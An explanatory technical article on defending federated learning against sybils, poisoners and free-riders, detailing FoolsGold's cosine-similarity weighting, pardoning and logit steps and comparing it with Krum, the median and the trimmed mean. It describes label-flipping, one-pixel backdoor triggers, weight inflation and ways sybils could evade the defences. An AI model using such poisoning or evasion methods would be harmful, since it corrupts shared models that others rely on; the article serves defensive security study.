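# Weighting Client Updates in Federated Learning Against Sybils, Poisoners and Free-Riders: FoolsGold and Its Alternatives

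## What is federated learning, and how can a client cheat?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. These owners, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or companies. A central server holds the shared model. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends back the result, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues, all then at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph would make good training data for a keyboard or photo app, but much of it is too private to upload.

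The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot easily tell an honest client from a dishonest one. A client can send an update that damages the model, pose as many clients at once, or send a fake update and receive the finished model without contributing to it. One family of defences gives each client a weight that the server computes from what the client sends. FoolsGold, from 2018, is the best known of these.

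### One training round

In each round of training, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the model's current parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each chosen client runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's error on that batch, makes that change, and repeats with the next batch. After one or more passes through its data, the client sends the server its update, the total change it has made to the parameters. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the old parameters to get the model for the next round.

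The standard way to average is FedAvg, short for federated averaging:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here wₜ is the shared parameters in round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total over all the clients in the round. A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. Letting clients take many steps between averages greatly reduces communication. In one test on images of handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds, compared with 626 for a version with a single step per round.

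The weak point is nₖ, because only the client knows it. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights should be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the smallest one reports 9,100 examples, its weight jumps to 0.91 and it largely controls the model. The server cannot inspect the data without defeating the purpose of federated learning. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and distinguishes a client that has little data and claims a normal amount from one that has a normal amount and claims far more. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a client can also inflate its weight without reporting a false number, by copying its own examples as many times as it wants.

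For this reason many researchers drop nₖ and take the plain mean, in which every client counts the same. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) do so in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, as does Nakamura (2026) in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*. But a cheat can then gain influence by posing as several clients.

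### Ten clients, one digit each

How hard it is to spot cheating depends a lot on how similar the honest clients' data are. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled one big dataset and dealt it out. Otherwise they are non-IID, as is normal on phones, because no single user's photos or messages represent everybody's.

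The extreme case that recurs throughout this literature uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Ten clients each hold images of a different digit. Trained on its own data alone, the client with the 3s would produce a model that labels every image a 3, and its update pushes the shared model in that direction. The other nine updates push the model in their own directions, and averaging all ten over many rounds still produces a model that can tell the digits apart.

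Fung and colleagues use this split and present it as a recreation of the original federated learning test, which was slightly milder. In that test, McMahan and colleagues sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had two digits. FedAvg still worked, but the setting that needed 20 rounds on shuffled data needed 229 on the sorted data.

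Non-IID data create a security problem because they make honest clients look suspicious. With IID data, honest updates resemble one another apart from random noise, so an update that points in a different direction deserves suspicion. But if each client holds only one digit, honest updates all point in different directions, and a server that discards the most unusual one may lose the only client with examples of a 1. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, also lists skewed client data among the factors that make poisoning easier.

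### What each kind of cheat wants

Poisoning means sending updates that make the model wrong. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to do badly on everything, and success is easy to see because accuracy collapses. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make particular mistakes but otherwise work normally, since people would notice and replace a model that failed everywhere. The simplest targeted attack is label-flipping, in which the attacker, for example, labels images of 1s as 7s and trains on them in the ordinary way. Targeted attacks are measured by their attack success rate, the share of the targeted test inputs that the final model gets wrong in the way the attacker intended.

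A backdoor is a targeted attack with a trigger. The attacker adds a small pattern to its training images, such as one white pixel in the bottom-right corner, and labels them all 7. The finished model classifies ordinary digits correctly but outputs 7 whenever the pixel is there. A backdoor is harder to detect than label-flipping because no ordinary test image contains the pattern.

Sybils are several clients that one adversary secretly runs, and they can be used for any of these attacks. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) also lists spying on other clients' data and prolonging training to waste everyone's computing time among the adversary's aims. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all, whether through malice or a broken disk, so a defence against Byzantine clients has to cope with the worst possible message. The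 term comes from research on computer networks that must keep working when some machines are faulty.

Free-riders are a different sort of cheat. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019), which introduced the idea, assumes that clients receive some reward for taking part, or at least the right to use the final model. A client with no data then has a reason to make up an update. The crudest way, which *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) analyses first, is to send the model back unchanged. The server can catch that easily, so serious free-riders disguise their fakes. Nakamura looks at federations of organisations, whose members may be business competitors with unequal costs and data. Contracts can oblige them to train but do not let the server check that they did.

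A poisoner wants to change the model, while a free-rider wants to receive an unharmed model without doing the work. Free-riders even depend on honest clients. Nakamura assumes that they are always a minority, because a federation made up mostly of free-riders would be unlikely to learn a useful model. A defence that works by weighting can defeat a poisoner by cutting its weight to zero. Doing the same to a free-rider improves the average a little, but the free-rider still gets the model unless the server also stops sending it.

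### Two attackers against ten honest clients

The experiment that motivated FoolsGold shows how little a targeted poisoner needs. Fung and colleagues trained a one-layer digit classifier on MNIST for 3,000 rounds with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit and contributing one gradient step on 50 examples per round. They then added one or two attackers whose only data were 1s labelled as 7s.

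| | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate (1s read as 7s) | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |

Two attackers among twelve clients destroyed the model's ability to recognize the digit 1, while its accuracy on the other digits fell by 1.4 percentage points. Only one honest client held real 1s, so the other nine had little influence on how the model classified them. One attacker matched that client's influence, and two outweighed it.

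The split in this toy example is about as favourable to the attacker as possible. If fifty honest clients had held 1s, two attackers would have achieved much less. But in other settings too, the damage depends on the number of sybils relative to the honest clients who hold the targeted class, and an adversary who can open two accounts can often open a hundred. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a label-flipping test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in which 4% of the clients were enough to cut the model's recall on the attacked class (the share of its images that the model recognises) by 10%.

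### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Before sybils became a concern, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single Byzantine client can make any fixed weighted average equal any value it chooses. If the attacker's weight is λ, the other clients' weighted updates add up to S, and the attacker wants the result to be U, it sends (U − S) / λ. Knowing S is a strong assumption, but a rough guess is enough to do plenty of harm. The obvious remedy is to replace the average with a summary that extreme values cannot shift much.

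Krum, a rule proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, picks one client's update and discards the rest. Suppose there are n clients and the server expects at most f bad ones. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest total. If the score covered all the updates, a few attackers could send extreme values to shift the centre of the whole group, and an accomplice could get its update picked by placing it exactly at the shifted centre. Multi-Krum, the more widely used version, averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it discards less of the honest clients' work. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first robustness proof for Multi-Krum, showing that the result stays within a bounded distance of the honest average provided that n is greater than 2f. The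 bound grows with the distance between honest updates, so the guarantee is weak when every client holds a different digit.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately, without using distances between updates. For each parameter, the server sorts the values the clients propose and takes the middle one. A client that proposes a million has no more effect than one that proposes a value slightly above the middle.

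The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server drops a fixed share β of the values from the top and the same share from the bottom, then averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both this rule and the median, and requires β to be at least the true share of bad clients and below one half. In its test on MNIST, the data were shuffled and spread evenly over 40 simulated machines, 5% of which trained on wrong labels. The wrong labels cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

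That is a good result for a few bad machines and IID data. Sybils change the first condition and real clients change the second.

If ten honest clients are joined by eleven sybils that all propose the same extreme value, the median of the 21 values is the sybils' value, for every parameter in the model. The trimmed mean can fail with a much smaller share of sybils. With 20 clients and β, the fraction trimmed from each end, set to 20%, the server removes the four highest and four lowest values. If five of the clients are sybils that send the same very large number, one of those numbers remains in the average. Raising β lets the server tolerate more sybils, but β must stay below 50% or there would be no values left to average.

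Krum fails because it favours updates that are close to one another, and sybils can send identical ones. Suppose there are ten honest clients and nine sybils that all send the same update, and the server has correctly guessed f = 9. Each update's score then covers its 19 − 9 − 2 = 8 nearest neighbours. Every sybil has eight identical companions, so its score is zero and Krum selects a sybil. Multi-Krum, keeping the ten best scores, takes all nine sybils and one honest client. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum excludes this case, since it requires 2f + 2 to be less than n. But the server does not control how many sybils join, and, as *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out, the server knows neither how many clients are Byzantine nor which ones they are.

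With non-IID data, the failure happens with fewer sybils. Honest clients with different digits send very different updates, so even a small cluster of sybils can look like the most trustworthy group. In their 2020 tests on the one-digit split, Fung and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of sybils as f, and it still did especially badly because it removed honest clients. The median and the trimmed mean have a similar problem because they discard extreme values, and on the parameters that recognise 1s, the one honest client with real 1s sends an extreme value.

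All of these rules distrust updates that differ from the majority's, so an attacker who can create enough fake clients can decide what counts as normal. FoolsGold instead cuts the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to one another.

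## How does FoolsGold decide how much each client counts?

FoolsGold depends on the assumption that sybils working towards the same goal send updates that resemble one another more than those of honest clients do, because honest clients hold different data. Fung and colleagues make this assumption only for targeted poisoning, where, for example, sybils that want the model to read 1s as 7s all have to push it in the same direction. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a paper on how safeguards around a model can leak information about its training data, compares the method to deleting near-duplicates from a dataset, with updates in place of examples.

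*SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, traces the idea to Auror, an older defence that also compares how clients change a few important parameters. Auror clusters the clients and treats the majority as honest, so it fails when most clients are sybils. FoolsGold instead treats a tight cluster as a sign of a possible attack.

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to stop sybils that all train on the same poisoned dataset ("clones") and stay in the federation ("remainers"). They distinguish clones from "act-alikes", which train on different datasets, and "clowns", which make up updates without any data. They also distinguish remainers from "churners", which leave and rejoin.

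In each round the server computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every client and multiplies the client's update by it. This weight replaces nₖ / n in FedAvg, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating how many examples it holds. Nothing changes on the clients' side. The steps below follow the 2020 paper, which rescales the clients' scores after the loop that computes them. The 2018 preprint has the same steps, but its pseudocode rescales each score inside that loop, before the server can know the largest one.

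### Comparing directions over many rounds

The server compares two updates by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Krum instead uses the distance between updates, which also depends on their lengths. A sybil can easily change the length of its update. For example, (1, 2) and (10, 20) are far apart, but their cosine similarity is 1. Changing the direction is harder, because the attack depends on it. Fung and colleagues add that the length of an honest update depends on the client's own training settings, which the server does not control.

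Two sybils with the same poisoned data do not send the same update, because stochastic gradient descent trains on small random batches. Their updates can differ a lot in any one round, and they differ more when the batches are smaller. If every client trained on its whole dataset at each step, identical data would produce identical updates, and the server could look for copies. But the server cannot enforce a batch size, because a sybil can ignore the setting.

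The server therefore compares running totals. For each client i, it keeps the sum of all the updates the client has sent so far:

Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢₜ

Adding up each client's updates over many rounds can make sybils easier to recognize, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each sybil's update is the same fixed vector of length 1 plus random noise of length 3, independent across rounds and clients. In a single round, the cosine similarity between two sybils' updates is about 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so they look unrelated. After 100 rounds, the fixed parts add up to a length of 100, but the noise partly cancels and adds up to only about 30. The similarity between the totals is then 100² / (100² + 30²), or about 0.92.

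The same arithmetic applies to two honest clients with the same kind of data if their updates keep pointing in a common direction. A long history therefore makes sybils easier to recognise, but it can also make such honest clients look like sybils.

### Ignoring parameters that do not matter

If the server compared updates across all of the model's parameters, sybils could easily disguise themselves, because many parameters hardly affect the model's answers. In MNIST, for example, the corners of the images are black, so the parameters attached to those pixels do almost nothing. One sybil could add a large random pattern to those parameters and another could subtract it. Their updates would then point in very different directions, but the patterns would cancel when the server added the updates together, and the attack would be just as strong.

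Fung and colleagues divide a model's parameters into three groups. The first group matters to accuracy and has to change for the attack to work. In an attack that makes the model confuse 1s with 7s, these are the parameters that distinguish the two digits. The second group, such as the parameters that distinguish 3s from 8s, matters to accuracy but not to the attack. The third matters to neither. The server should compare clients only on the first two groups, which the paper calls indicative features.

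To find the parameters that matter most, the server looks at the model's output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a score for each class. A large parameter in this layer has a large effect on the predicted probabilities, so the server measures a parameter's importance by its size. It normalises the sizes across the classes so that no class counts for more than another. It can then either ignore every parameter below a threshold (the "hard" version) or let each one count in proportion to its importance (the "soft" version).

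Fung and colleagues print the formula for cosine similarity only without these importance weights. With a weight sₖ for each parameter k, the usual formula is:

csᵢⱼ = Σₖ sₖ Hᵢₖ Hⱼₖ / √( Σₖ sₖ Hᵢₖ² · Σₖ sₖ Hⱼₖ² )

Here csᵢⱼ is the similarity between clients i and j, and Hᵢₖ is client i's total change to parameter k. In the hard version, every sₖ is 0 or 1. If every sₖ is 1, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity.

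The sorting leaves out parameters that matter to the attack but not to accuracy. The one-pixel backdoor needs such parameters, because the corner pixel is normally black. They start small, so the filter gives them little weight at first. This may not matter much for the backdoor that Fung and colleagues test. Their sybils label entire images of ordinary digits as 7, so their updates should resemble one another on other parameters too.

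In deep networks the server compares clients only on the last layer, since the size of a parameter in earlier layers does not translate directly into an effect on the output. For SqueezeNet, one of the image classifiers in the tests, the server compares roughly 5,000 of the 727,000 parameters. Fung and colleagues leave better measures of parameter importance for deep networks to future work. They tested the running totals and the parameter filter separately and switched both off in most of their experiments, so most of their results come from a simpler rule that compares whole output-layer updates from the current round.

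### Finding each client's closest match

For each client, the server keeps only the highest of its similarities to the other clients:

vᵢ = maxⱼ csᵢⱼ

FoolsGold bases each client's weight on its maximum similarity to any other client, because an average would make sybils hard to detect among many honest clients. If two sybils with a similarity of 0.95 joined 98 honest clients that had zero similarity to everyone else, each sybil's average similarity to the others would be about 0.01. Its maximum would be 0.95 however many honest clients there were, and adding more sybils could raise it but not lower it.

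A high maximum does not prove guilt, because honest clients can resemble sybils by accident. In the 1-to-7 attack, the honest client with the 7s also pushes the model to answer 7 more often. Fung and colleagues therefore add a step they call pardoning. For every pair of clients, if client j has a higher maximum than client i, the server reduces the similarity that counts against client i:

csᵢⱼ ← csᵢⱼ · vᵢ / vⱼ, if vⱼ > vᵢ

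Pardoning is based on the idea that a sybil usually has a near-twin, while an honest client that resembles it does not. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 and an honest client's highest similarity is 0.7, the honest client's similarity to the sybils is multiplied by 0.7 / 0.95. The sybils' similarity to the honest client does not change, so csᵢⱼ and csⱼᵢ can differ after pardoning.

The ratio makes sense only if both maxima are positive. If a client's updates point away from every other client's, its maximum is negative, and multiplying by the ratio can turn a negative similarity into a positive one. If the other client's maximum is close to zero, the result can be far above 1. The printed algorithm has no rule for this case, so an implementation has to add one.

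### From similarity to weight

Next the server turns similarity into a score that is high for distinctive clients. It takes the highest similarity again, now after pardoning, and subtracts it from 1:

αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ csᵢⱼ

It then divides every score by the largest one:

αᵢ ← αᵢ / maxⱼ αⱼ

Dividing every score by the largest one gives the most distinctive client a score of 1. Fung and colleagues justify this by assuming that at least one client is honest, so at least one should keep full weight. The division also protects a federation with no attackers. If ten honest clients each had a highest similarity of 0.8 to any other client, their scores would all be 0.2 before the division and 1 after it, and none would lose weight.

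Using these scores directly as weights would leave sybils some influence, since even very similar updates rarely have a similarity of exactly 1. Suppose 990 sybils had a similarity of 0.99 to one another and ten honest clients had scores of 1. Each sybil would score only 0.01, but together the sybils would have a weight of 9.9, against 10 for the honest clients. An attacker could offset any such penalty by opening more accounts.

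The server therefore applies the logit function, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches out the scores near 0 and 1:

αᵢ ← κ · ( ln( αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) ) + 0.5 )

The server sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Sybils with low scores then get a weight of 0, so their updates have no effect however many sybils there are. Honest clients with only a little similarity to others get a weight of 1. For the most distinctive client, the fraction inside the logarithm has a zero denominator, so the formula gives infinity, which the server sets to 1. The constant κ (kappa), a "confidence parameter", controls how sharply the function separates clients. Fung and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments.

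Finally, the server adds the weighted updates to the model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ αᵢ · Δᵢ

The server computes similarities from the clients' running totals, but it applies the weights to the updates of the current round. It then adds the weighted updates together, so the model moves further when more clients keep their weight. Ten honest clients at full weight move it ten times as far as the plain mean would, and the clients' learning rate has to allow for that. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes FoolsGold with an extra step, in which the server divides the weights by their total to get a weighted average. This changes the size of each step but not the relative influence of the clients.

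### An example with four clients

In an invented example, κ is 1 and a federation has two sybils and two honest clients, H1 and H2. The sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. H1 happens to have a similarity of 0.7 to each sybil. H2 has a similarity of 0.1 to H1 and 0.05 to each sybil.

| Step | Each sybil | H1 | H2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest similarity | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Highest similarity after pardoning | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
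| One minus that | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| After rescaling | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| After the logit step | −2.43 | 0.46 | infinite |
| Final weight | 0 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Final weight without pardoning | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H1's similarity to the sybils falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.95 ≈ 0.52, so its score is 0.48. Dividing by H2's score of 0.986 raises this to 0.49, and the logit step then gives ln(0.49 / 0.51) + 0.5 ≈ 0.46.

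Without pardoning, H1's score would be 0.3 and H2's would be 0.9. Dividing H1's score by H2's gives 0.33, which the logit step turns into −0.19, so H1's weight would be 0. If H1 were the only client with images of 7s, the model would stop learning from genuine 7s. With pardoning, the server shrinks H1's updates by a little over half but still uses them.

Pardoning helps H1 only because the sybils are more similar to each other than to H1. If one sybil leaves, the other's closest match is H1, and both have a highest similarity of 0.7. Because these maximums are equal, the server pardons neither client. Both end up with a rescaled score of about 0.30 and a weight of 0. The attack fails, but the server also ignores H1, an honest client, so only H2's updates train the model.

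### The cut-offs

With κ = 1 it is easy to find the scores at which a client starts to lose weight and at which it loses all of it. Let x be a client's score after rescaling. The weight reaches 1 when ln(x / (1 − x)) + 0.5 = 1, so the logarithm has to be 0.5. Solving for x gives:

x = e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62

The weight reaches 0 when the logarithm is −0.5, and that happens at:

x = e^−0.5 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.38

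A client with a score above 0.62 keeps its full weight, and a client below 0.38 gets none. Between these values the weight rises quickly, so small differences in similarity can change a client's weight a lot. A score of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.30, 0.50 gives 0.50, and 0.55 gives 0.70.

These cut-offs apply to rescaled scores, so a client's weight also depends on how distinctive the other clients are. If at least one client resembles nobody, a client without pardoning keeps full weight up to a similarity of about 0.38 and has zero weight from about 0.62. If the most distinctive client has a score of only 0.5 before rescaling, a client without pardoning keeps full weight up to a similarity of 0.69 and has zero weight from 0.81.

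One unusual client can therefore cause the others to lose their weight. Suppose one of the ten honest clients, who all had a highest similarity of 0.8 and full weight, is replaced by a client whose highest similarity is 0.1. The new client's score is close to 1, so the other nine have rescaled scores of about 0.2 and get no weight. Pardoning does not help them, because they all have the same highest similarity.

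Pardoning raises the limits for an honest client that resembles sybils. If v is the client's highest similarity, and its closest match is a sybil whose own maximum is 0.95, the pardoned similarity is v² / 0.95. Setting this equal to 0.38 and 0.62 shows that the client keeps full weight up to v ≈ 0.60 and some weight up to v ≈ 0.77, provided that someone else resembles no other client. H1, at 0.7, therefore gets partial weight. An honest client with a similarity of 0.8 to the sybils would get zero weight.

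For other values of κ, the paper is inconsistent. Its appendix, in an argument that training converges, gives two thresholds for a client's highest similarity. The client should lose all its weight above the first and keep all of it below the second:

1 − e^(−0.5κ) / (1 + e^(−0.5κ)) and 1 − e^(0.5κ) / (1 + e^(0.5κ))

At κ = 1 these are 0.62 and 0.38, which correspond to scores of 0.38 and 0.62 if the largest score is 1 before rescaling. At any other positive κ they disagree with the printed logit formula. With κ = 2, the printed formula gives no weight below a score of 0.38 and full weight above 0.50, while the appendix implies 0.27 and 0.73. The appendix would be right if the formula divided the logarithm by κ:

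αᵢ ← ln( αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) ) / κ + 0.5

A larger κ narrows the range in which clients keep part of their weight under the printed formula, but widens it under this one. The difference does not affect the published results, because those experiments used κ = 1. But Fung and colleagues suggest setting κ according to how similar the server expects the clients' data to be, and anyone who does so must choose between the two formulas.

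### What the method needs

FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers, unlike Krum and the trimmed mean. However, the server must see each client's update to compare it with the others. This rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that hides individual updates from the server by revealing only their sum.

FoolsGold also requires synchronous training rounds, in which the server waits for the clients' updates and then combines them all at once. Fung and colleagues don't explain this requirement, but the method compares all the clients together. If updates arrived one by one, the server would have to weight an early sybil before receiving the other sybils' updates.

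The running totals only work if clients keep the same identity. A sybil that leaves and returns under a new name starts again from zero, so the server has to judge it by a single noisy update. In the simplified calculation above, two such sybils had a similarity of only 0.1, low enough for full weight. The threat model allows this, because Fung and colleagues assume that the adversary can get around CAPTCHAs, device keys and other account checks. The totals also build up slowly when the server picks only a few clients per round, as it does with phones. If it picked 1% of them each time, a client would need about 10,000 rounds to accumulate 100 updates.

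For every class, at least one honest client must hold examples. Otherwise the model could not learn that class from anyone, whatever the weights. Both papers state this condition, although Fung and colleagues list only "at least one honest client" on the slides for their 2020 talk. The honest clients do not need to be a majority. No step of the algorithm depends on one, and Fung and colleagues designed one of their tests with 990 sybils and ten honest clients, although *SoK* lists an honest majority among FoolsGold's conditions.

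It is less clear how different the honest clients' data must be. The slides list non-IID data as an assumption, and *SoK* classifies FoolsGold as a method for non-IID data. The 2020 paper says it does not rely on non-IID data, because random batches make honest updates differ even when the clients' data are alike. This is true in a single round, but how well it holds over a long history depends on how much of the honest updates is noise.

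FoolsGold also does not protect against very long updates. Cosine similarity ignores length, and a weight of 1 leaves an update's length unchanged. A single attacker whose updates resemble no other client's could therefore send one a thousand times the normal length and keep full weight. Fung and colleagues leave this attack out of their threat model, on the grounds that other defences already detect updates of abnormal length. A server that uses FoolsGold has to run one of those defences as well.

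## Does FoolsGold stop the attacks it was built for?

FoolsGold mostly stopped the attacks it was built for in its inventors' own tests. When five or more sybils trained on the same poisoned data and sent the resulting updates unaltered, the model almost never made the mistake they wanted. A single attacker did far more harm, though, and sybils can evade the defence by coordinating to look different from one another.

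### Four datasets, one class per client

Fung and colleagues wrote a prototype in about 600 lines of Python and tried it on four classification tasks.

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Honest clients | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10 | One layer |
| KDDCup99 | Network traffic, normal or malicious | 494,020 | 23 | One layer |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,500 | 50 | One layer |
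| VGGFace2 | Faces of ten people | 7,380 | 10 | SqueezeNet or VGGNet |

They picked each dataset for an unusual property. KDDCup99 describes each connection with only 41 features, and its classes range from 5 examples to more than 280,000. Amazon has very few examples but 10,000 features. VGGFace2 needs a deep network, so they started from SqueezeNet and the much larger VGGNet (128 million parameters), both pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection.

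The main runs had one honest client per class, and each was the only client holding its class. To these, Fung and colleagues added one attacker, then five sybils with the same goal, then five groups of five sybils, with each group trying to make the model confuse its own pair of classes. On KDDCup99 they replaced the five groups with an attack that simultaneously relabelled five kinds of malicious traffic as normal. The most lopsided test had 990 sybils and ten honest clients on MNIST. Sybils in a group shared a poisoned dataset but drew their own random batches.

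These runs left out the update history and the parameter filter by default, so the main results are good evidence for the simpler rule but weaker evidence for the complete method. Each client took one training step per round, after an early comparison showed almost no difference from FedAvg.

### Five sybils, and 990

The slides for Fung and colleagues' 2020 talk give figures for two of the datasets, rounded here to whole percentages except for very small rates.

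| | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success | VGGFace2 accuracy | VGGFace2 attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, plain averaging | 91% | – | 75% | – |
| No attack, FoolsGold | 92% | – | 78% | – |
| 1 attacker | 74% | 23% | 62% | 44% |
| 5 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 990 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | – | – |

Under plain averaging, two attackers made the MNIST model classify 96% of 1s as 7s. With FoolsGold, 990 attackers achieved nothing. FoolsGold also did no visible harm when there were no attackers, at least on this split of the data.

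The result does not depend on the choice of 1s and 7s. In an appendix to a later version of the 2018 preprint, Fung and colleagues ran the five-sybil attack on MNIST for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, and the highest attack success rate was 2%. They also tested two simple ways to make sybils look less alike without tampering with their updates directly. In one, the sybils mixed correctly labelled data into their poisoned data, in proportions from 20% to 80%. The attack success rate on MNIST never averaged more than 0.3%, and on KDDCup99 and Amazon it was zero. In the other, all clients trained on smaller batches, which makes each update noisier. Even with one example per batch, the attack mostly failed, except on Amazon, where it succeeded 4.76% of the time. Fung and colleagues attributed this to Amazon's 10,000 features, which make the similarity between two noisy updates vary more.

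### Against Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Fung and colleagues compared FoolsGold with the older rules on MNIST, with one digit class per client, raising the number of sybils from 0 to 9. They tested both label-flipping (1s labelled as 7s) and the one-pixel backdoor. Plain averaging failed as soon as the sybils outnumbered the single honest client opposing them. Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of sybils grew. FoolsGold still resisted both attacks with nine sybils.

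Multi-Krum failed even though Fung and colleagues set f to the true number of sybils. They tried the trimmed mean only with β at 10% and 20%. With ten honest clients, 20% covers only two sybils, and nine would have needed 47%, so its failure at the higher counts partly reflects a setting that was too low. The median needs no such setting and should in principle cope with any minority, including nine sybils out of 19 clients. It failed because it treated the one honest client with 1s as an outlier.

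The FoolsGold paper also tests a defence called RONI, for "reject on negative influence". The server keeps its own small test set and rejects any update that makes the model worse on it. With 10,000 test images covering all the digits, five sybils and ten honest clients, every client got a negative total score except the honest one that held the 1s. An update from a client with only 4s makes the model worse at other digits, so the server cannot tell it from an attack.

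Multi-Krum also needs a good guess at f to stop a different kind of attack, which the 2020 paper calls training inflation. Many federations stop training when the error or the size of the updates stops falling. Five sybils among ten honest clients with shuffled MNIST data kept training going for as long as the attacker wanted. Multi-Krum prevented this when f exceeded the number of sybils but failed when f was 2. Fung and colleagues do not report testing FoolsGold against this attack, which is outside the targeted poisoning that FoolsGold was designed to stop.

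### Removing one part at a time

Fung and colleagues ran three experiments to check whether FoolsGold needs its update history, pardoning and logit step. For each part, they chose a test that should be hard without it, and ran the test with and without that part. The last column gives the error on the class that the attacker wants the model to output.

| Test | Version | Overall error | Attack success | Error on favoured class |
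| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 sybils, MNIST, noisy updates | Complete | 13.6% | 0.26% | 13.2% |
| | No history | 17.8% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| Five relabellings, KDDCup99 | Complete | 4.1% | 0.57% | 19.7% |
| | No pardoning | 19.8% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 990 sybils, MNIST | Complete | 15.6% | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| | No logit step | 47.3% | 92.9% | 19.1% |

In the history test, the sybils' data were 80% poisoned and every client trained on one example at a time. Neither condition had helped the sybils much on its own, even though the default runs kept no history. Together, they raised the attack success rate to 35.3% without the history, and turning it on brought the rate back to almost nothing. This is the best evidence that the running totals are worth keeping. Fung and colleagues also attribute the mixed-data result to the history, but if their stated default applied to that test, there was no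 history to use.

Without pardoning, the attack on KDDCup99 failed completely, but the model also failed to recognize normal traffic. The honest client with the normal traffic sent updates in the same direction as the sybils, so the server cut its weight along with theirs. Normal traffic is about a fifth of the data, so this mistake accounts for nearly all of the 19.8% error. Pardoning restored most of that client's influence, but the model still got 19.7% of normal traffic wrong. The experiment has no figure for an undefended model, so it is unclear how much of that error FoolsGold caused.

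The logit step matters when there are a great many sybils. Without it, each of the 990 sybils kept a little weight, and their combined weight was enough for the attack to succeed. The attack also caused errors on digits it did not target, since the targeted digit makes up only about a tenth of the test images and the overall error was 47.3%.

With 990 sybils, the complete version has an error of 15.6% here, which would be an accuracy of about 84%, but the accuracy in the slides is 91% for the same attack. Fung and colleagues do not explain the difference, though the history may have been on in one set of runs and off in the other. The overall error is also labelled a training error in the preprint and a test error in the 2020 paper.

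### A lone attacker

A lone poisoner has no other sybil to resemble, so its closest match is usually an honest client, often the one who holds the class the attacker favours. Pardoning cannot separate the two, so the server penalises both.

On MNIST, overall accuracy was lower with FoolsGold than with no defence. In the earlier experiment with one attacker and no defence, accuracy across all ten digits works out at about 86%, compared with 74% with FoolsGold. FoolsGold did reduce the attack success rate, from 35.9% to 23%. The exact gap in accuracy is uncertain because these were separate experiments with the same basic set-up, but twelve points is a lot.

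When a single client attacked with the one-pixel backdoor, the attack success rate was zero, but the model's accuracy dropped below 80% because it had become bad at recognising real 7s. The server had, in effect, also discarded the updates of the honest client with the 7s. The same thing happened with a single attacker on KDDCup99, where the server wrongly treated an honest client as the attacker's accomplice.

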